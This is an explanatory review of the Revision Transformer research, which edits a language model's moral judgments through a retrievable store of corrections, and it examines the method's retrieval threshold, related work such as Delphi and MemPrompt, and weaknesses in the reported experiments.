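# Revision Transformers: Correcting a Language Model's Moral Judgments Through an Editable Memory

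## Why correct a model's moral judgments without retraining it

The Revision Transformer (RiT) corrects a language model's answers to moral questions without changing the model. Users write corrections into a separate store called the revision corpus. When a new question closely resembles a stored correction, the system places that correction before the question in the model's input. A component called the revision engine stores the corrections and finds the right one.

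Felix Friedrich, Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting, computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, posted the first version of the paper in October 2022 as *Revision Transformers: Getting RiT of No-Nos*. They presented the work under a new title, *Revision Transformers: Instructing Language Models to Change Their Values*, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in Kraków, held from September 30 to October 4, 2023. The 2022 abstract ended on the prospect of "more transparent and personalized AI models", but the conference version omits the word "personalized".

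A language model is a program that produces text, and its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Pretraining sets these numbers by having the model predict words across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, adjusting the parameters so that the model behaves more like the examples in it.

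Examples or information in a model's prompt, the text it receives as input, can change its answer without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. RiT is a form of retrieval-augmented generation in which the collection consists of moral corrections.

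### The moral direction

RiT is most useful with a model whose moral answers are already mostly acceptable, because nobody can write a correction for everything. The Darmstadt group's confidence that a model could meet this condition came from its earlier study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), which looked for traces of moral judgment inside Google's language model BERT.

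They started with 54 verbs, some plainly good ("congratulate"), some plainly bad ("murder") and some neutral, and put each verb into ten question templates such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?". A sentence encoder, which is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector), converted the questions, and the researchers averaged the ten vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the averages differ most. It accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and they named it the moral direction, **m**. A phrase with vector **u** gets its moral score by projection onto that direction:

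score(**u**, **m**) = **u** · **m**

The researchers scaled BERT's scores so that "kill people" scored −1. "Killing time" scored 0.4, so the score depends on more than the verb. They also asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 crowdworkers in ten countries 117 yes-or-no questions. BERT's scores correlated with the share of yes answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some scores were still far from people's answers. BERT gave "eating meat" −0.6, while the crowdworkers gave it 0.8.

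Schramowski and colleagues write that they do not aim to show that models "understand" morality, and that nobody should use the scores for actual advice. TU Darmstadt went further in its press release on the paper, *How to "detox" potentially offensive language from an AI* (2022), concluding that "a language model contains a moral world view". In a control experiment, the researchers replaced their chosen verbs with random ones, and the correlation with human opinion disappeared or was only moderate, so some of the moral signal comes from their choice of verbs.

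The choice of encoder also matters. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth et al., 2022), which Schramowski and Kersting co-wrote, repeated the procedure with an English model. Averaging the model's word-level vectors gave a correlation of −0.13 with human answers, compared with 0.86 after the model was trained to represent whole sentences. Some models did well without that training (a Chinese one reached 0.70), but many gave close to random scores. The models also relied heavily on single words and handled negation poorly.

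A direction among sentence vectors also doesn't show that a model will give mostly acceptable answers to questions, which RiT needs. The closest evidence in the 2021 paper is a small test of GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI. With two example questions in the prompt, GPT-3 matched the human yes-or-no verdicts 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for random guessing.

Researchers have since moved from a single direction to several. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports clearly separable directions for different moral foundations, the categories (care, fairness, loyalty and so on) that some psychologists use to describe moral concerns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also fits a separate direction for each of six foundations, but these directions separate moral text from neutral text, not right from wrong. Finer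 detail is harder to recover. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to reconstruct people's detailed moral categorizations from the internal activations of several models, and the best one reached an R² of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

### Delphi

The other result that RiT builds on is Delphi, a model deliberately trained to make moral judgments, whereas the moral direction came out of ordinary pretraining. Its developers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released Delphi in October 2021 as a paper and a public website. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

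Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on common-sense questions before it was fine-tuned on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowd-sourced judgments on everyday situations. Part of this collection was later used to test RiT. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict: "killing a bear" is wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" is okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" is wrong.

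The judgments came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and Delphi's answers reflect this. For example, Delphi returns "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also tested about 8,000 statements that apply human rights to particular groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people.

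Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires from moral psychology and found several inconsistencies. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action in line with society's traditions can never be wrong and the claim that such an action may be wrong. On the questionnaires it never endorsed harming someone for the greater good, yet it approved of pulling a switch so that a runaway streetcar kills one worker instead of five. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the same streetcar. The different answers about the switch and the push are weak evidence of a fault, because people also find the push less acceptable.

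Friedrich and colleagues cite this study as evidence that Delphi is inconsistent, using the trolley case as their example. But the study found that overall Delphi had learned "a surprisingly consistent ethical framework", with exceptions, and that this was roughly the framework of the young, liberal, well-educated Westerners who had supplied most of the labels. The consistency is arguably the more useful finding in the case for RiT, because a model that reliably reproduces one group's values will keep making judgments that are wrong by everyone else's.

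### The argument for editable values

Friedrich and colleagues start from the fact that moral values differ between people and cultures. The surveys behind the moral direction show such differences. On a scale from −1 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes), having a gun for self-defense scored −0.7 among the Darmstadt students and 0.0 among the international crowdworkers. Eating meat scored 0.0 among the students and 0.8 among the crowdworkers.

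Values also change over time, so a model that learned them once will go out of date. The support for this claim is weaker, because the paper cites work by Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues on language models as "temporal knowledge bases", which concerns facts that expire. The claim about values is still plausible, but the cited work is not evidence of how quickly a model's moral answers become outdated.

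If values vary this much, fine-tuning on one dataset "can likely never fully satisfy" a whole population. For example, Fraser and colleagues point out that Delphi's training data reduced annotators' disagreements to one label per situation. They also report that an early version of the Delphi website answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Many Americans would object to each answer, and those who did could not change it for themselves.

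In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning of Machine Ethics*, Schramowski (2023) makes the same argument and calls Delphi partly a failure. His example is that Delphi handled carrying a gun correctly for Texas and Germany but not for Florida. This example is slightly odd, since the answer depends on the law and a legal database would settle it.

A single round of training can give a model more than one moral outlook. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that multilingual models give different moral responses in different languages and do not simply apply English norms to the others. Hämmerl and colleagues also found such differences, although they did not reliably match the differences between human populations. Developers can also train a model to predict the spread of opinion on a question instead of a single verdict. It is therefore safer to claim only that whoever assembles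 the training data determines the mix of outlooks, and that an individual user has no say in it.

### Internal and external revision

A dissatisfied user could in principle retrain the model. Friedrich and colleagues reply that the cost puts this out of reach of nearly everyone except a few companies and institutions. They sort the alternatives by where the change happens. Internal revision alters the model's parameters, and external revision supplies information from outside them. They see problems with each kind of internal revision:

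- Ordinary fine-tuning, as in Delphi, works, but it is too expensive to repeat whenever a correction arrives and does not lend itself to individual customization.
- Cheaper variants train only a small set of numbers. Adapter tuning adds small trainable layers to the model, bias tuning adjusts only the constants added inside each layer, and prompt tuning learns vectors that go in front of the input. The authors' objection is that these still need a large dataset and a careful search for good training settings.
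- Model editing locates the part of the network responsible for a particular fact and changes it there. At the time of writing, they say, this worked only for factual knowledge that the model had already seen in training.

These remarks date from 2022 and 2023, and the ones about cost are now the most out of date. In May 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced QLoRA, which compresses a model and trains a small add-on, and used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. Most people don't have such a card at home, but it doesn't take a large company to get one. The claim about large datasets looks too strong even by Delphi's results. Jiang and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the examples, which is at most about 1,700 judgments, although their starting model was large and had already been trained on common-sense tasks.

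Model editing has also advanced. In late 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues, whose earlier work the RiT paper cites, showed that they could change thousands of facts in one operation. Each of those facts had a definite new answer to write in. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a contested moral judgment.

Ease of editing is a stronger reason to use RiT than cost, which matters less as training gets cheaper. Each correction in RiT is a sentence that the user can read and can delete without disturbing the others. The user can also see when the system used it. Fine-tuning spreads its effect over many parameters, and although a user can remove an adapter, this discards everything the adapter learned, not just the one mistaken judgment.

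External revision already existed in 2022. Earlier retrieval systems drew on large factual collections such as Wikipedia, and their developers usually trained the retrieval step. Friedrich and colleagues leave that step untrained and apply it to moral judgments, where data is scarce and there may be no single correct answer. They also improve the model through repeated human feedback, as other groups had done, but they add the feedback to RiT's revision corpus instead of using it for further fine-tuning.

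*Revision Transformers* does not propose moving every value out of the parameters, since the pretrained model still has to answer when no correction applies. It also argues that users should not be able to overwrite some values, such as a "general Moral Code", and that changing these should require an organized update of the parameters. It does not specify what belongs in such a code or who would decide. RiT works because text in the prompt can override what the parameters would otherwise produce, so keeping a value in the parameters does not by itself protect it from a user who stores the opposite.

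## How the revision engine works

The revision engine processes a question before it reaches the language model. With the default settings it either adds one stored correction to the prompt or adds nothing. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. A sentence encoder turns the new question and every entry in the revision corpus into vectors.
2. The revision engine computes how similar the question's vector is to each entry's vector.
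3. It drops every entry whose similarity is not above the similarity threshold, *t*.
4. From the remaining entries it takes the *c* most similar. The default is *c* = 1.
5. It places these entries in front of the question. If no entry passes the threshold, the question stays as it is.
6. The language model generates an answer.
7. The user reads the answer and can add, change or delete entries in the revision corpus.

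The corpus can also come from an existing dataset instead of individual users, as Friedrich points out in *Generative AI*, a slide presentation that covers RiT.

### Choosing an entry

RiT uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. If **q** is the vector of the question and **e** the vector of a stored entry, then

cos(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**e**‖)

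The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Friedrich and colleagues set *t* to 0.875, so the angle must be below about 29 degrees.

Let *K* be the set of entries with cos(**q**, **e**) > *t*. The engine selects

*C*ᵣ = the subset *S* of *K*, with at most *c* entries, that has the largest sum of cos(**q**, **e**) over all **e** in *S*

With *c* = 1, the engine selects only the best match, if it passes the threshold. The paper's pseudocode makes clear that the engine ranks entries by their similarity to the question. The paper's equation instead adds up the entries themselves, which would not rank them by relevance.

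The experiments use Sentence Transformers' *sentence-t5-xl*, a public encoder that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. The value *t* = 0.875 is specific to this encoder, because encoders differ in how high they score unrelated sentences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that one family of encoders gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar. Using RiT with a different encoder therefore requires choosing *t* again.

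### Two prompt formats

Without a correction, the prompt for a question about air travel is "Question: Should I travel by plane? Answer:", and the language model continues from there. A correction goes in front of this text in one of two formats.

In the statement format, the correction is the word "Context:" followed by a sentence such as "Traveling by plane is bad for the environment." The model then has to infer advice about traveling from a claim about the environment.

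In the question-and-answer format, a correction is stored as a question and its answer. One about air travel could be "Question: Is it okay to fly? Answer: No, it's bad for the environment." The model's input then includes the answer to a very similar question, which the model can repeat.

The main experiments use the question-and-answer format, so a model can do well in them without reasoning from a correction. There is evidence that models tend to copy the answer instead. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, gave two text-generating models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, product reviews to label as positive or negative. The examples in the prompt included the review itself, with either the right or the wrong label. When the label was wrong, GPT-J repeated it 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. With no examples, GPT-J labeled 73.2% of the reviews correctly, so it would have chosen the wrong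 label only about 27% of the time on its own.

Lyu and colleagues also found that wrong labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random, but considerable harm when they closely resembled the test review. A close match therefore makes a stored answer more influential, which helps RiT if the answer fits the new question and hurts it otherwise. Lyu and colleagues did not test T0, the language model used in the RiT experiments, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

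### The aircraft example

Friedrich and colleagues illustrate the role of similarity by putting one stored statement, "Aircrafts pollute the environment," in front of each of three questions and comparing the answers with and without it.

| Question | Similarity | Passes *t* = 0.875? | Answer without the statement | Answer with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do aircrafts pollute the environment? | 0.94 | Yes | No | Yes, they are a major source of pollution |
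| Are aircrafts bad for the environment? | 0.90 | Yes | No, they are good for it | Yes, they are bad for it |
| What is the fastest option to travel to New York? | 0.69 | No | A direct flight | Flying |

The pollution question is the easiest test because the statement contains the answer. Deciding whether aircraft are bad for the environment takes one more small step, which is to infer that polluting is bad.

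With the default threshold, RiT would have blocked the statement for the New York question. The authors supplied it anyway, and the model still recommended flying. They conclude that the language model can itself distinguish relevant contexts from irrelevant ones, even if the threshold is low.

This single example is weak support for that conclusion. The fact that aircraft pollute is irrelevant to which way of traveling is fastest, so the statement did not suggest a plausible wrong answer. The example also uses plain statements, whereas the main experiments use stored questions with answers, where copying is a greater risk.

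The paper also cites earlier work for the claim that a model can ignore irrelevant context. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, each with a passage about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer. BERT's score fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average when the researchers marked the question and the passage as separate segments, but it fell by 12.4 points, about 40% of its original value, when they joined them into one text.

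Petroni and colleagues suspect that BERT is robust because it was trained to tell whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa, a similar model without that training, was easier to mislead. RiT joins the context and the question into one text, and T5, the model T0 is based on, didn't have that training either. The BERT result is therefore only weak evidence about whether T0 will ignore a bad match.

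Friedrich and colleagues also argue that RiT filters for relevance twice, since the encoder and the language model both derive from T5. The shared origin could equally be a weakness, because both filters may miss a distinction that T5 handles badly.

### When RiT asks for feedback

The paper distinguishes three outcomes after the model has answered:

- The answer conflicts with the user's values. The user then adds an entry or changes an existing one.
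- RiT found no entry above the threshold. The answer may be right or wrong, but RiT tells the user that it found nothing and invites a correction.
- RiT found a relevant entry and the answer fits the user's values, so the user has nothing to do.

"Revision Transformers" describes the model as "uncertain" when RiT finds no similar entry in the corpus. RiT does not measure how confident the language model is in its answer. It would therefore report uncertainty about a question such as "Should I kill people?" if nobody had stored anything like it, however reliably the model answers it. RiT also gives no warning when it finds a similar but misleading entry, so the user has to notice the mistake.

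In the paper's pseudocode, RiT collects feedback after generating an answer and does not then generate a new one, so a correction helps only with later questions. A user who wants a corrected answer immediately has to ask the question again, and it then matches the stored question exactly, with a similarity of 1.

### Where it can fail

Friedrich and colleagues trace wrong answers to three parts of the system: the revision corpus, the retrieval step and the language model.

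If the corpus has no suitable entry, a user can write one. The authors also suggest that RiT could show the user the closest entry below the threshold to accept or reject. This would help users who know that something is missing but aren't sure what to write. Both options take the user's time, and a stricter threshold means more requests.

Sometimes a suitable entry exists but the engine doesn't select it. *Revision Transformers* proposes training the retrieval step for these cases, which would remove part of RiT's appeal, since it currently works without any training. The choice of encoder may contribute to the problem. Sentence Transformers says it is good at judging sentence similarity but "doesn't perform that well for semantic search tasks", which require finding text that answers a query, not just text that resembles it. The question-and-answer format probably suits this encoder better,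 because the engine can compare one question with another.

The language model can still answer wrongly when the engine selects the right entry. In that case, the authors think the model itself needs revision, perhaps with a training method that takes less compute, such as adapters. A developer who did this would have to choose the training prompts carefully. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models trained only with closely similar examples in the prompt became more prone to copy labels blindly than models trained with contrasting examples. RiT's own prompts contain only similar entries, so training on them could make the model follow corrections more often but less selectively.

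The hardest case is an entry that closely resembles the question but calls for the opposite verdict, which can happen when the wording differs only slightly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios from earlier studies, in one case changing a single letter so that cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". Another scenario described someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. Changing the last part to "buying food for their children" lowered people's average rating from 2.56 to −0.32, but the rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini barely moved, from 3.7 to 3.81. So the language model can't be relied on to catch a distinction that the encoder misses.

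Negation is a particular problem for encoders. Cao used nine encoders to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The negation scored between 0.93 and 0.97, so it would have passed RiT's threshold with all nine. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and would have failed with two. Cao did not test RiT's encoder, and scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable. The ordering is still a bad sign, because eight encoders scored the negation higher than the paraphrase and the ninth scored them equally.

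The encoders did better on a larger set of sentences. In about 77% of cases, they placed two sentences that people had rated as very similar closer together than a sentence and its negation. Cao improved the results without retraining the encoder by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that differ most between sentences and their negations. Nobody appears to have tried this with RiT.

Friedrich and colleagues ask what happens if someone inverts an entry's verdict and the entry "remains highly relevant". They treat this mainly as misuse and call for methods to detect malicious corrections. They also suggest that the language model's own moral judgments could help filter entries. It is hard to see how that would work, because RiT is meant to override those judgments when a user disagrees with them. A legitimate correction could contradict the model in the same way as a malicious one.

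Users can fix accidental mismatches one at a time by storing more specific entries. If a correction about shaming someone keeps coming up for questions about shaving, the user can add an entry about shaving, and with *c* = 1 the engine uses the closer match.

### MemPrompt

Like RiT, *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stored feedback and retrieved it for later questions. It used GPT-3, but its users corrected the model's understanding of a question instead of its answer.

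In MemPrompt, GPT-3 outputs its interpretation of a question and then answers it. For example, when a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 interpreted this as a word that sounds similar and answered "wood". The user explained that "similar to" refers to meaning, and MemPrompt stored the explanation with the question. When the user later asked for a word similar to "surprised", MemPrompt added the explanation to the prompt and GPT-3 answered "amazed". Unlike RiT, MemPrompt also includes worked examples in the prompt that show how to use such explanations.

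Madaan and colleagues argue that people can give this kind of feedback without knowing the right answer. This clearly helps with factual questions, but it matters less for RiT, where an answer is correct if it matches the user's own view.

MemPrompt was tested on two moral tasks with data from Delphi, using 1,000 test items. Whenever GPT-3 gave a wrong answer, a simulated user supplied the dataset's annotation as feedback. In the category task, the feedback was one of ten moral categories, such as loyalty, cheating or harm, and accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0%. In the free-text task, the feedback was a short description of the principle at stake, and accuracy rose from 34.4% to 45.2%. Some of the categories nearly give away the verdict, since an action labeled "betrayal" is rarely judged okay. The scores are also not comparable with RiT's, because MemPrompt had to distinguish "good" from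 "okay", which was a major source of its errors.

The free-text task is more informative for RiT because Madaan and colleagues also tested it with an ordinary sentence encoder for retrieval. With that encoder, accuracy rose by only 4.1 points, to 38.5%, instead of by 10.8 points. The gain was smaller because situations can share a principle without sharing words. For example, filling in a false time sheet at work and telling your parents that you are studying while you're at a party are both lies to authority, but their descriptions have little wording in common.

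The researchers reached 45.2% by training a separate model to write a rough guess at the principle behind a new situation, then searching the stored feedback for the closest match to that guess. They had first tried to train an encoder to place situations with the same principle close together, but the training was unstable. Friedrich and colleagues' proposal to fix poor matches by training the retrieval step could run into the same problem.

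RiT relies on an ordinary encoder and a high threshold, so each correction is likely to affect only closely similar situations. Correcting the model about the time sheet probably won't improve its answer about the party. But the free-text task may make this problem look worse than it is, because Madaan and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult by choosing situations from the longest 1% in the dataset.

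MemPrompt also made the opposite mistake of retrieving feedback that matched a situation's topic but not its moral issue. In one example, a person was pleased to see on Instagram that an ex-girlfriend was less pretty than before. MemPrompt retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, with the verdict "good". According to the dataset, the situation was about judging people by their looks, with the verdict "bad".

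Friedrich and colleagues say RiT differs from MemPrompt partly because MemPrompt assumes unlimited memory and context length (the amount of text that fits in a prompt). They are wrong about context length. Like RiT with its default settings, MemPrompt retrieves only the closest entry and uses it only if it passes a similarity threshold. The description better fits GROW-PROMPT, a system Madaan and colleagues built for comparison. It fills the prompt with as much recent feedback as possible, but even GROW-PROMPT is restricted to GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). It cost about three times as much to run as MemPrompt. On questions about word meanings, sounds and usage, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 98% for MemPrompt, while on scrambled words the two were nearly equal.

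MemPrompt's memory grows with every piece of feedback, which Madaan and colleagues list as a limitation. They expect that the memory could grow by orders of magnitude in real use, and they propose keeping it only as a buffer between rounds of retraining. RiT has the same problem, because its corpus grows with every correction and the engine compares each question with all of the entries.

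## What the experiments measured and found

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether stored corrections could make a language model's answers agree with a large dataset of moral judgments. They took the corrections from the dataset instead of having users write them, so the results measure how well RiT reproduces existing labels, not how people would use it.

The main experiments use RiT's default settings and T0, which can attempt new tasks without seeing examples.

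### The questions

The questions come from the "agreement" part of the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) calls them yes/no questions, in which the model has to agree or disagree with a statement that contains a moral judgment.

The statements began as "rules of thumb" in an older dataset called Social Chemistry. Its creators took everyday situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories, and asked crowdworkers to write down the social norms involved. Delphi's developers then used semi-automatic rules to produce an opposite version of each norm. One pair looks like this:

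- "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend." The correct answer is "Yes, it's ok."
- "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend." The correct answer is "No, it's ok."

Each answer gives a "yes" or "no" verdict on the statement and then a verdict on the action, so both answers in a pair end the same way.

This part of the Norm Bank has 398,468 training entries, 39,606 validation entries and 39,440 test entries. RiT needs no training, so Friedrich and colleagues used the training entries to fill the revision corpus. They used the validation entries, normally used to adjust a model's settings, to imitate a user's choices. They kept the test entries for scoring.

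### Scoring the answers

The main measure was polarity accuracy, the share of answers whose positive or negative verdict matched the dataset's. To compute it automatically, the researchers used a list from the Delphi project that sorts about 1,000 common phrases, such as "it's okay" and "it's rude", into positive and negative.

For yes/no questions, Jiang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if both halves match. Friedrich and colleagues describe their measure as "in the spirit of" Delphi's but don't specify whether a wrong "yes" or "no" makes an answer wrong. It is therefore unclear how they would score the answer "Yes, it's ok" to the second statement above, where "it's ok" is the correct judgment of the action but "yes" affirms a statement the model should have rejected.

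The paper also reports scores for how much the model's wording overlaps with the dataset's. BLEU-1 is based on shared single words and BLEU-3 on shared sequences of up to three words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR also gives credit for related word forms. These scores are hard to interpret for answers of three or four words, because a model can raise them by adopting the dataset's stock phrases without changing its moral judgments.

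### The main results

| System | Entries in the revision corpus | Polarity accuracy | BLEU-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 alone | 0 | 63% | 0.25 |
| RiT with all training entries | 398,468 | 86% | 0.65 |
| iRiT, after one round of simulated feedback | 29,825 | 86% | 0.63 |
| i²RiT, after two rounds | 32,912 | 91% | 0.69 |

With the full corpus, accuracy rises by 23 points without any change to T0's parameters. The other overlap scores also rise, such as METEOR, which goes from 0.33 to 0.68.

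The researchers also tested RiT on Bloom, a family of openly available language models. Accuracy rose from 67% to 82% for the version with 3 billion parameters and from 71% to 90% for the version with 176 billion, so the method isn't specific to T0. The larger model gained more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may start from a higher baseline. Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 gave acceptable answers to 79.5% of Norm Bank questions without any examples. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it also covers questions that ask for a free-form judgment. A model with a higher baseline would need fewer corrections but leave RiT less room to improve the score.

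Friedrich and colleagues call T0's 63% "noteworthy" and take it as support for the idea that language models contain a moral direction. The support is modest, because half of the statements call for agreement and half for disagreement, so a system that always agreed would get 50% of the verdicts right. A user who began with T0 would have to correct more than a third of its verdicts on statements like these.

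### How the smaller corpus came about

The paper's main evidence that RiT works with little data is that iRiT's accuracy stays at 86% with a corpus only 7.5% of the size of the full one.

To build it, they used all 398,468 training entries to answer the validation questions and kept only the entries that helped T0 answer one correctly. The validation set, in their words, "acts as a proxy for the user selection".

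This is a good way to shrink a large corpus, but a user who starts from nothing has neither 398,468 labeled entries to choose from nor 39,606 labeled questions for finding out which entries work. iRiT needs fewer entries than the full version when it runs, but building it required more labeled data.

A rough calculation (not in the paper) shows that the simulated user also did more than correct mistakes. If T0 gets 63% of the validation questions right, as it does with the test questions, it gets about 14,700 wrong. With one retrieved entry per question, those mistakes can account for at most 14,700 of the 29,825 entries in the corpus. At least half of the entries must therefore come from questions that T0 would have answered correctly anyway, and a real user would have little reason to write corrections for these.

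Friedrich and colleagues introduce this experiment as one in which an empty corpus gradually fills up, but they report results only for the final corpus. It has nearly 30,000 entries, far more than one person is likely to write. Accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 corrections would be the most useful result for a new user. The gain from the first hundred could be negligible, or it could be large for someone who repeatedly asks about the same few subjects.

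### Why a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues found that RiT answers more accurately when the retrieved entry is more similar to the question. They compared test questions whose best match scored at least 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, and accuracy increased at each step. But overall accuracy fell when they raised the threshold *t* so that RiT accepted only closer matches.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of questions. Overall accuracy is an average over questions with and without a stored entry in the prompt:

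overall accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the share of questions for which RiT finds an entry, *a* is its accuracy on those questions, and *b* is the language model's accuracy on the others. Raising the threshold *t* increases *a* but reduces *p*, so the unaided model answers more of the questions. When *t* is close to 1, RiT finds almost no entries and performs like T0 alone.

With the iRiT corpus and the default threshold, RiT found an entry for about 35,000 of the 40,000 test questions, and its overall accuracy was 86%. If T0 answered the other 5,000 with its usual 63% accuracy, RiT was right on about 89% of the questions with an entry. If a stricter threshold raised that 89% to 95% but left only half of the questions with an entry, overall accuracy would fall to 79%.

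The authors warn that a very low threshold could let in irrelevant entries. This is plausible, but the only trend they describe is that accuracy falls as *t* rises, which by itself is a reason to lower the threshold. In these experiments, the threshold is most clearly useful for identifying questions on which to ask the user for help.

Similarity alone can't explain accuracy either. The full corpus contains every entry in the iRiT corpus, so its best match for any question is at least as similar, and at least as many questions have a match. Yet accuracy is the same 86% with either corpus. The selection probably removed entries that were similar to a question but misleading. If so, the quality of the corrections matters as well as their similarity, and a user who adds many hasty ones could make RiT worse.

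### The second round

i²RiT targeted the roughly 5,000 test questions for which iRiT had found no entry. After another round of simulated feedback, it found entries for about 3,000 of them. The corpus grew by 3,087 entries, and accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

This 5-point gain is larger than the 3,000 questions can easily explain, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. If T0 had answered those questions with its usual 63% accuracy, it would have gotten about 1,110 wrong, and correcting all of them would add 2.8 points to the overall score. If the new entries had worked only as well as the old ones, with 89% of answers correct, the gain would have been about 2 points.

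Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy. The true gain could be as small as just over 4 points, but that is still about 1,600 more correct answers. For all of them to come from the 3,000 questions, T0 must previously have answered fewer than half of those questions correctly.

That is possible, because questions without a close match may be unusual and therefore harder. The new entries may also have helped with other questions that they matched more closely than the old entries did. Separate accuracy figures for the 3,000 questions and for the rest would settle the matter.

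Their two descriptions of this round also differ. In the overview of the experiments, the further feedback comes from the validation set, as in the first round. In the results, they start with the test questions that had no entry and use the validation set to help find context for them. The second description fits better, because the corpus grew by about one entry for each question that gained an entry.

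If the second description is right, the researchers chose the new entries to fill gaps in the corpus's coverage of the same questions used for scoring. This reasonably imitates a user who notices a gap and fills it, and it doesn't mean that the test answers entered the corpus. But the 91% would then be the accuracy on questions the researchers had already checked for gaps, and accuracy on new questions would probably be lower.

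### Wrong judgments and wrong wording

Friedrich and colleagues report that T0 often gives the right justification with the wrong "yes" or "no", especially for negatively phrased questions, so some of its mistakes are not moral mistakes. A person asked "Shouldn't you do …?" can reply "No, you shouldn't", but the expected answer in the dataset is "Yes, you shouldn't". People often treat the two replies as equivalent, so the researchers regard the absolute scores as helpful indicators but advise taking them "with a grain of salt".

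The problem affects the improvement as well as the absolute scores. A stored question and answer gives T0 both a moral judgment and an example of how the dataset words its answers, so some of the rise from 63% to 86% could come from T0 learning that wording.

Results for GPT-3 in *Delphi* suggest that this effect can be large. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3 three randomly chosen examples and tested it on 1,000 yes/no questions. Automatic matching rated 56.2% of its written answers correct, while human judges accepted 73.1%. With 30 random examples, the figures were 82.9% and 81.6%. The extra examples raised the automatic score by about 27 points but the human score by only 8.5, so most of the gain in the automatic score probably came from changes in wording.

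RiT adds only one example, and T0 is a different model, so these numbers don't show how much of RiT's gain is due to wording. Friedrich and colleagues could have measured this by putting a random, unrelated entry before each question. Any improvement over T0 alone would come from the form of the example, and the further improvement with the retrieved entry would come from its content. They could also have asked people to judge a sample of answers, as the Delphi researchers did.

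### Copying the nearest answer

The experiments also lack a baseline with no language model, which would find the most similar stored question and return its answer unchanged. Testing this would take little extra work because the revision engine already retrieves that entry.

If copying alone scored close to 86%, most of RiT's performance would come from looking up similar questions, and T0 would mainly be useful when the corpus had no match. If copying scored much lower, T0 would have to be adapting or rejecting stored answers, as the researchers hope a language model can. Other models have been found to often copy the answer to a near-identical example, so there is a serious possibility that most of RiT's performance comes from lookup.

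The paired statements would make this test more informative. Suppose that for the statement "It's wrong to turn down trips …", the engine retrieves "It's okay to turn down trips …" with the answer "Yes, it's ok". A model that copied this answer would judge the action correctly but respond incorrectly to the statement. A model that changed "yes" to "no" would be doing more than copying.

### Comparison with Delphi

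Delphi is the obvious comparison because its developers fine-tuned it on the same collection. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi scored 98.1% on the yes/no test questions by automatic matching. Human judges accepted 94.8% of a sample of its answers.

The data for RiT and Delphi appear to match. RiT's full corpus has the same number of entries as Delphi's yes/no training set, and the 40,000 test questions that Friedrich and colleagues mention are close to the 39,440 in Delphi's yes/no test set. The measures are similar but may not be identical, because it is unclear whether RiT's answers needed the right "yes" or "no" to count as correct. If they didn't, RiT's measure is more lenient and the true gap is larger.

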